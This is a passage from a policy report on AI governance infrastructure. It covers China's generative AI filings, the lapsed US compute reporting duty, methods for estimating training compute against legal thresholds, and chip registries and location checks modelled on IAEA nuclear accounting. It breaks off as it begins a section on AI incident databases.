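China has had national AI filings for longer and has many more of them. McKernon and colleagues trace the system to rules announced in 2021 on recommendation algorithms. Providers of algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Later rules extended the system to synthetic content and, in August 2023, to generative AI services for the public. The lists of algorithms now contain thousands of entries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, reported 302 completed filings for generative AI services by the end of 2024, and the total had passed 600 by November 2025.

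In practice, a company must complete a filing before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. It must test the chatbot, largely for political and other forbidden content, and submit the results. Officials can delay or refuse the application, so the process works more like a licence than a registration. A firm that builds an app on a model with a completed filing can use a simpler local procedure, and it must display the model's name and filing number. App stores also enforce the rules. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the 2023 rules took effect.

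This is strong evidence that a register fills up when companies can't reach customers without an entry, which is the rule Hadfield and colleagues proposed. It is weaker evidence that their registry would work, because China combines the rule with official approval and close control of the internet. China's register also serves a different purpose. It covers public services of any size, so a simple customer service bot needs a filing, while a powerful model used only for research inside a company does not. The published entries don't show which models took the most compute to train.

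### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States had a national reporting requirement for about fifteen months but never finished a system to support it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report planned and current training, who owned the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests.

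The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full capacity. These reports gave officials a way to notice training that a developer had not mentioned.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their recent activities and their plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers and add little safety information, and preferred two updates a year. The bureau had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

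The revocation came before there was much chance to see how the system worked. McKernon and colleagues reported in 2024 that no model had reached the general threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released a month after the revocation, was among the first to pass it. The duty depended on an executive order, so a new president could end it in a day without asking Congress.

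Congress has not replaced it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a pending bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require much more than registration. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for not filing. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

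## Measuring training compute when no one keeps the accounts

The EU's list of systemic-risk models and the American definitions of a frontier model both depend on training compute, which developers calculate themselves. Officials have no records of their own to check the figure against, and two careful people can arrive at different totals for the same model.

### Why laws count operations

Lawmakers care about how dangerous a model is, but nobody can test that before the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute in advance. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so the company has to reserve them and knows roughly how much arithmetic they will do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell developers to estimate the compute before the main training run starts. If the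 estimate reaches the EU's threshold, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission, even if training has barely begun. If it falls short, they must keep monitoring the total, because later training could take the model over the threshold.

The Commission also likes compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, so a law needs only one threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson described this as a fairly straightforward test that companies should find easy to apply.

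Companies can probably measure their training compute easily, but an official who wants to check their figures has a much harder job. A tax inspector can compare the salary on someone's return with what the employer reported, but nobody files a second report on a training run. The developer's logs show how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently. A cloud company's bills show only the number of chips and the time, and only if the developer rented its chips. The finished model is little help, because anyone who downloads it can count its parameters but can't tell how much text it was trained on.

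The Commission has had the power to demand access to frontier models since August 2026, and its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Access lets the staff test what a model can do, but they would still have to ask the developer how much compute was used to train it.

### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model:

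training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations in all. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

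That is almost four times the EU threshold and well below the American one of 10^26.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, multiplying by the full trillion will overstate its compute twentyfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

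training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

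This run would be about three times the American threshold.

With complete records, the two methods should give similar answers. They can differ a little because some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which adds chip time but isn't counted in the first formula. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work. Outsiders can make a larger error by assuming the wrong numerical precision. Many chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count both kinds equally, so confusing the two formats makes an estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

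### When utilisation decides the answer

Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's methods. In the example above, that range gives totals between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26, so the model is over the American line either way. With 30,000 chips instead of 100,000, the answer depends on the guess:

| Utilisation | Training compute | Above 10^26? |
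|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The run crosses the legal threshold at about 43%. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips the developer had used, and on which dates, still couldn't tell whether the law applied.

Even the developer's own figure may be uncertain, especially before training ends. The EU guidelines allow any method of estimation, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may use 1.04 × 10^25, and one that estimates 1.4 × 10^25 may use 9.8 × 10^24. For any estimate between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the permitted error alone could put the model above or below the 10^25 threshold. Notifications must nevertheless give the figure to two significant digits. The requirement to describe the method is more useful, because an official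 can at least check whether the assumptions are reasonable.

### What belongs in the total

Both formulas work best for a single training run, but developers now train models in several stages. After the main run, called pre-training, they fine-tune the model. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. They often use AI models to write synthetic data, which makes up some of the training material.

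The EU's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it must count the work of generating all 100. By the same logic, the many attempts in reinforcement learning probably count too, though the guidelines don't discuss them. (For the lower threshold of 10^23, developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.)

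New York's definition covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to a commentary by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. California uses the same wording, and neither definition mentions synthetic data.

| Use of compute | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | New York and California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
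| Fine-tuning and other later training | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns from | Does not count | Not mentioned |

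The law does not specify whether operations used to generate synthetic data count as training compute, and this could determine whether a model exceeds the 10^26 threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for later training and another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 with the data generation and 9.5 × 10^25 without it. New York's new AI office could settle the question, since it can make rules to carry out the law.

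The last row of the table may matter more. Under the EU's guidelines, when a developer distils a large model into a small one, the compute used to produce the large model is not counted in the small model's total. This is practical, because the developer of the small model may not know how much compute the large one took, but it also weakens the link between compute and capability.

A company that modifies another company's model can face a stricter limit because the original developer didn't disclose its training compute. The EU's one-third rule sets the limit at a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifying company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For Llama 3.1, whose compute anyone can calculate, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. For an equally large model whose compute is unknown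 and can't be estimated, it is 3.3 × 10^24, about a quarter as much. The problem would largely disappear if the Commission published the compute figures it receives along with its list of models.

The American definitions lead to a different result. New York counts a developer as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A start-up that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, although the modified model still counts as a frontier model.

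### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI keeps the closest thing to a public record of training compute. Its database covered more than 3,700 models as of late November 2026, according to its *AI scaling*. Epoch uses the developer's published compute figure when there is one. Otherwise it prefers to calculate compute from the model and its data, because calculating from the hardware usually requires guessing how much of its capacity was used.

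OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so estimates rely on indirect evidence. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip and a utilisation of one third, that comes to between 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 falls within this range, but Epoch also relied on secondhand reports about the hardware, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

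Epoch grades its compute estimates by uncertainty, and its three grades have 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction. Its guide gives GPT-4 as an example of the least certain grade. GPT-4's range would then run from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the EU and the American thresholds.

When Epoch AI knows too little about a model's size and hardware, it estimates the model's training compute from test scores. It takes models with known training compute, fits a curve relating compute to performance on each test, and uses the curve to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. To check the method, Epoch hid the known figures for several models and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put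 it above the EU's threshold. Epoch doesn't use this method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also reflect the compute they use while answering.

A company's total hardware is also a poor guide to how much compute it used to train any one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025. With one million, a developer could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time. OpenAI also uses its chips for experiments and to serve around a billion users.

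These errors matter much less for a model far above the threshold. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations in training. Even if that estimate is three times too high, the model passed the American threshold, and an outsider could confidently challenge xAI if it claimed otherwise.

### How many models are over the lines

Epoch's published list has 33 models above 10^25 operations, and another 22 that Epoch couldn't rule out. Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, and one of those is a preliminary figure for a model still in training. Two models, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have central estimates above 10^26, though the Claude Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative.

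The newest models on that list date from mid-2025, so 33 is an old count. Epoch treats later versions built on the same training run as one model, and it can't include models that developers have never revealed.

Forecasts give some idea of the numbers since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Both forecasts extrapolate from estimates like those described above, so errors in the estimates carry over to the forecasts.

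The public evidence may be getting worse. A September 2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to the same summary, the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, someone should have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026. Perhaps nobody did, since Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that he didn't expect another pre-training run of even 10^27 until 2027. But a regulator who relied on public figures couldn't tell whether no such run had happened or one had been kept secret.

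### What a fixed number captures over time

The threshold of 10^25 was meant to catch only the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that a handful of companies were making such models and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. A training run of that size now uses about 2% of the compute that Grok 4's did. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would take about 17 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the EU and American thresholds.

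A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, and it can miss smaller, exceptional ones. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. Transformer, citing Epoch, reports that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and put more effort into later training. Both the EU and the American states count that later training, so the difference between the two models' legal totals may be smaller.

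Training compute figures don't include the compute a model uses after release. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to give a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses 8 × 10^17, a thousand times as much. This may produce a far better answer without changing the model's training compute.

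Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, and the real ratio surely varies by task. Repeated attempts help most where answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. They are also becoming affordable. According to Epoch's September summary, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance is falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

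### Thresholds as a first filter

Critics and defenders of thresholds disagree less than they seem to. In work reviewed by Ansari, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Pistillo and colleagues, whose work Ansari also reviews, defend thresholds as practical but want regulators to add capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari would keep thresholds as a "pre-screen" to identify models worth examining.

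That seems right for the EU, where providers' objections and the Commission's power to designate models can correct some of the filter's mistakes. The objections are probably more reliable, because providers have an incentive to show that they should be exempt but not to report that a small model is unusually dangerous. New York's definition of a frontier model allows neither correction, so it excludes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations whatever the model can do.

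A filter also has to leave officials with a manageable number of models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without reopening the AI Act, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. It had not committed to a change by April, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold. Ansari still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September.

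Raising the threshold would reduce the number of unexceptional models on the list. It would also exclude more models that are small but capable, and developers could more easily stay below the threshold by restructuring their training. The Commission would then depend more on designating models itself, which requires evidence of what they can do.

Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. This would cover few models. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would be that close to the largest run. But regulators would need to know how big the largest run was. Transformer found estimates for xAI's biggest run that ranged from about 10^26 operations to 10^27. A threshold of one tenth would be 10^25 on the lower estimate, the same as the EU's threshold, and 10^26 on the higher one,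 the same as New York's.

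## Registers of AI chips and data centres, and the nuclear model for checking them

If officials had a list of AI chips with their owners and locations, they could check the compute a developer reports against independent evidence. No government is known to keep such a list. Chip companies, distributors, customs offices and data centres each hold part of the information, and several rules assume that someone can combine it.

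### Rules that assume a list of chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. An official can check the paperwork for a sale to Malaysia, but the ban works only if the chips then stay in Malaysia. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale and notice if it moves on through a third country. The controls provide no way to do either.

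Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has also covered some chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold.

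The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. To apply it, an exporter must know which chips are at each site, which customers use them and who owns those customers. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, so operators will start to create some of these records, but each will see only its own customers.

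Proposals for cloud companies to check their customers have the same weakness. Ansari describes one by Egan and Heim, under which each provider would track the chip-hours a customer uses and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. Providers would have to pool their records to notice a customer who splits work between them.

Treaty proposals need the most complete list, because a limit on large training runs fails if one country has a large undeclared cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of every advanced chip's serial number, past owners, location and declared use, along with audits of the sites that hold the chips. It warns that such a system could become "symbolic rather than operational" without credible checks.

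### The American chip location bill

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to use some method of detecting diversion. As of 5 December 2026 it was not law, but it was close to becoming law. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that a House committee approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

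The duty has become looser. An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The March 2026 committee version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, requires reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would be enough if the Commerce Department chose them. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The word "periodic" allows the department to require surprise visits but doesn't oblige it to.

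The department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the committee's timetable stays unchanged and the bill becomes law this month, the requirement need not start until December 2027. It would apply only to chips exported or transferred abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to a request for comment. Faisal reports that later, on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software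 that can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia may therefore own the first large register of chips abroad.

### One chip from factory to scrap

A full chip registry would need a new record each time a chip changes owner, location or condition. Most of these records already exist somewhere, but those for resale and scrapping are often missing or private.

| Event | Record the registry needs | Who usually holds it now |
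|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, model, and the number of working chips made | The factory and the chip designer |
| First sale | Buyer, date, declared destination, any export licence | The designer, server makers, distributors and customs |
| Resale | New owner and new location | The seller and the buyer |
| Installation | Site, server and operator | The data centre, and sometimes the chip designer |
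| Failure | Serial numbers of the broken chip and its replacement | The data centre and whoever honours the warranty |
| Scrapping | Proof that someone destroyed the chip | The recycler, if anyone |

Each chip's serial number has to be hard to copy. Printed labels are easy to copy, but Nvidia also builds a secret key into the H100's silicon, which the chip can use to prove its identity electronically. The registry must also record which board each chip is on and which server each board is in, because customs officers see crates of servers rather than individual chips.

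Even a perfect manufacturing record can list the wrong customer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the Chinese firm Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but a registry would have needed to show who the buyers were acting for.

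Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries rather than directly to users, according to Tom's Hardware, so its sales records may miss the last one or two owners. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department use its existing powers to require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. This would fill the resale row of the table without new legislation, but only for owners who comply.

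Chip failures are common enough to matter when checking a register. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is about 9 faults per 100 chips a year, although not every fault meant a dead chip. The owner of 100,000 chips could plausibly report thousands of failures a year, and an inspector who never sees those chips can't tell whether some of them are working elsewhere.

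### What a location check can prove

In the method that legislators have discussed most, a server at a known place sends a chip a coded question and times the answer, which the chip signs with its built-in key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because the delay may come from distance or a busy network.

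A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in the wrong country, and officials need a registry of where it should be to judge whether to worry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published by IAPS, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that they reveal little while chips are in transit or storage. Diverted chips are also likely to be moving at those times.

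*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends timed checks backed by inspections. It also recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, through every resale. CSET expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their shortcomings limit their value and have received too little attention.

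Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a software-based system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. A larger IAPS estimate, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Both estimates are small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case.

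### What outsiders have counted

Epoch AI publishes counts of AI chips sold and of large data centres. It estimates each company's chip sales mainly from company accounts and analysts' figures, so it can't tell where a particular chip went. For data centres it uses satellite images, building permits and company statements. These sources work well for a giant campus with its own power supply but badly for a few hundred servers in a rented hall. By Epoch's own estimate, its data-centre list covered about 15% of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered worldwide as of late 2025.

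The EU has an official register of data centres, but it exists for energy policy. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy and water use every year. They don't have to list their chips, and the public sees only totals.

Estimates of diverted chips are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought compute equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

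Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is mostly a guess. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, and got 700,000. The two results are closer than their wide ranges would suggest, but both depend on the same few journalists and may include some of the same chips.

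Earlier estimates agree. CNAS researchers put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. But Epoch also borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the three estimates are far from independent and their agreement is limited evidence.

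Trade records reveal far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, around half a percent of the sum in the Super Micro case alone.

### Chips sold before the register opens

A registry can record every chip made after it opens and still miss those already in use. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled, or about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. A registry that opened in 2027 would have to find or estimate all of that compute, plus everything sold in 2026.

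If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and the registry captured every new chip, it would cover half the stock after one year and seven eighths after three. But the old chips would remain unregistered. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, so 1% of the 2025 stock would be enough for almost seven such runs at once.

Chip designers could supply records of their past sales, so that officials could compare the total with what owners declare. A software update might also let chips already in use respond to location checks. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Transformer, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. Honest owners would probably install the update, but owners of smuggled chips wouldn't, and without a list of past sales nobody would know whose responses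 were missing.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for half a century. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must make an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes. The country submits an initial report listing all its nuclear material covered by the agreement. Inspectors visit the sites, count and weigh what is there, take samples and compare the results with the report.

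After that, each site keeps accounts like those of a warehouse. It records every delivery, shipment and loss, and takes a physical inventory at intervals, usually once a year. The inspectors then calculate the material balance:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 380 kg and ends with 118.5 kg. It should have 120 kg, so 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Even without theft, the difference is rarely exactly zero, because scales are imprecise and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes.

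Inspectors therefore compare the difference with the expected measurement error. If the errors in the four terms are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. A difference of 1.5 kg is unremarkable when the combined error is 1 kg, but if the combined error were 0.2 kg, the difference would be more than seven times as large as the error and the plant would have to explain it.

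At large plants, the measurement error can be larger than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear weapon. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times that amount. The IAEA therefore supplements accounts with cameras, seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and unannounced visits.

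### Testing a country's first declaration

The balance can't reveal material that a country left out of its opening stock and keeps hidden. In the early 1990s the IAEA had to check the initial reports of two countries that had run secret programmes, so it reconstructed what their plants had produced.

In its report, submitted in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and had laboratories analyse the dust. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several operations over several years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel.

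American satellite photographs showed two sites nearby that looked like undeclared waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was false, but without access to the waste they couldn't determine whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

South Africa submitted its report in October 1991. The country had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before it joined the treaty, though it admitted this only in March 1993. Inspectors went through years of operating records from its enrichment plant and calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have made. Their first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. The South Africans then provided more records, let inspectors visit undeclared sites and made former staff available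 for interviews. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

The outcomes differed more because of inspectors' access than because of the accounting. In both countries, inspectors compared the declared stock with a separate estimate of past production, and the first comparison left questions. Only South Africa gave inspectors the access they needed to answer them.

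### The balance of an invented chip fleet

The same equation works for a cloud company's chips. The errors here come from misread labels, chips in transit and broken chips thrown away without paperwork.

| Term | Chips | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 200 |
| Additions | 30,000 | 100 |
| Removals (sold or scrapped) | 8,000 | 300 |
| Closing stock | 119,500 | 200 |

The company should have 122,000 chips, so 2,500 are unaccounted for. The combined error is √(200² + 100² + 300² + 200²), or about 424. The gap is almost six times as large, so careless counting is unlikely to explain it.

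Now suppose the company really started with 120,000 chips but left the same 20,000 out of both its first declaration and its closing count. Both figures are too low by the same amount, so the gap is still 2,500. Annual balances could go on for a decade without exposing the hidden cluster. An inspector would have to find it as the IAEA did in North Korea, by comparing the declaration with past production and sales or by looking for the building.

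The Singaporean company Megaspeed is a real example, though most of the terms are missing. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a gap of about 50,000. No outside party has published figures for removals or the likely error, and some of the chips may have been in storage or on their way to a site. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. The Associated Press reports that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and that Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country again. The gap was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

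### Where chips differ from plutonium

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in some ways. Plutonium comes as powder and liquid, and one kilogram looks like another, whereas each chip has a serial number that an inspector can compare with the list. If an owner replaced 500 missing chips with 500 others, the total would be correct, but the serial numbers wouldn't match the list.

Serial numbers also let inspectors detect missing chips by checking a small random sample of those listed. In the invented fleet, about 2% of the chips are missing. An inspector who picks 150 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The sample size needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so the number of chips is less of a problem than it seems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*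 (2025) proposes similar checks on the owners and locations of chips from manufacture to destruction.

Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips in 2023, so a registry could start by recording chips at a small number of sites. He rates such a registry as feasible in the near term, and physical inspections as feasible now. He also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is how IAEA seals work.

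Other differences make chips easier to smuggle than nuclear material. Chips are small, legal to own in most places and useful to ordinary businesses, so a crate of them attracts less attention than a flask of plutonium. They also give off no radiation. Dust from a nuclear plant can show what the plant did years earlier, but a switched-off chip carries no comparable trace of the models it trained. A large data centre is easier to spot by its power use and heat, though neither shows what the chips inside are computing.

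The nuclear comparison fails most seriously on remote use. A country has to possess plutonium to make a bomb from it, but a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips that never leave Malaysia. Inspectors would not detect this by checking the register, because every serial number and location would match and no chips would be unaccounted for.

Officials would then need a record of what the chips were doing and for whom. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simple log in which data-centre operators record the type, size and purpose of each job. It concludes that this would give only weak assurance, because an operator could enter one large training run as several small ones. A more detailed log that inspectors could test by repeating parts of the computation would be harder to fake, but Ansari judges that the methods for doing this still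 need research.

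## Databases of AI incidents

An incident database collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. Officials can use lists of models and chips to find out what exists, but not which systems hurt people once in use. Airlines and hospitals have gathered incident reports for decades, but journalists and volunteers still supply most of the public record for AI. The first legal duties to report AI incidents are new and narrow.

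### One incident, from detection to new rules

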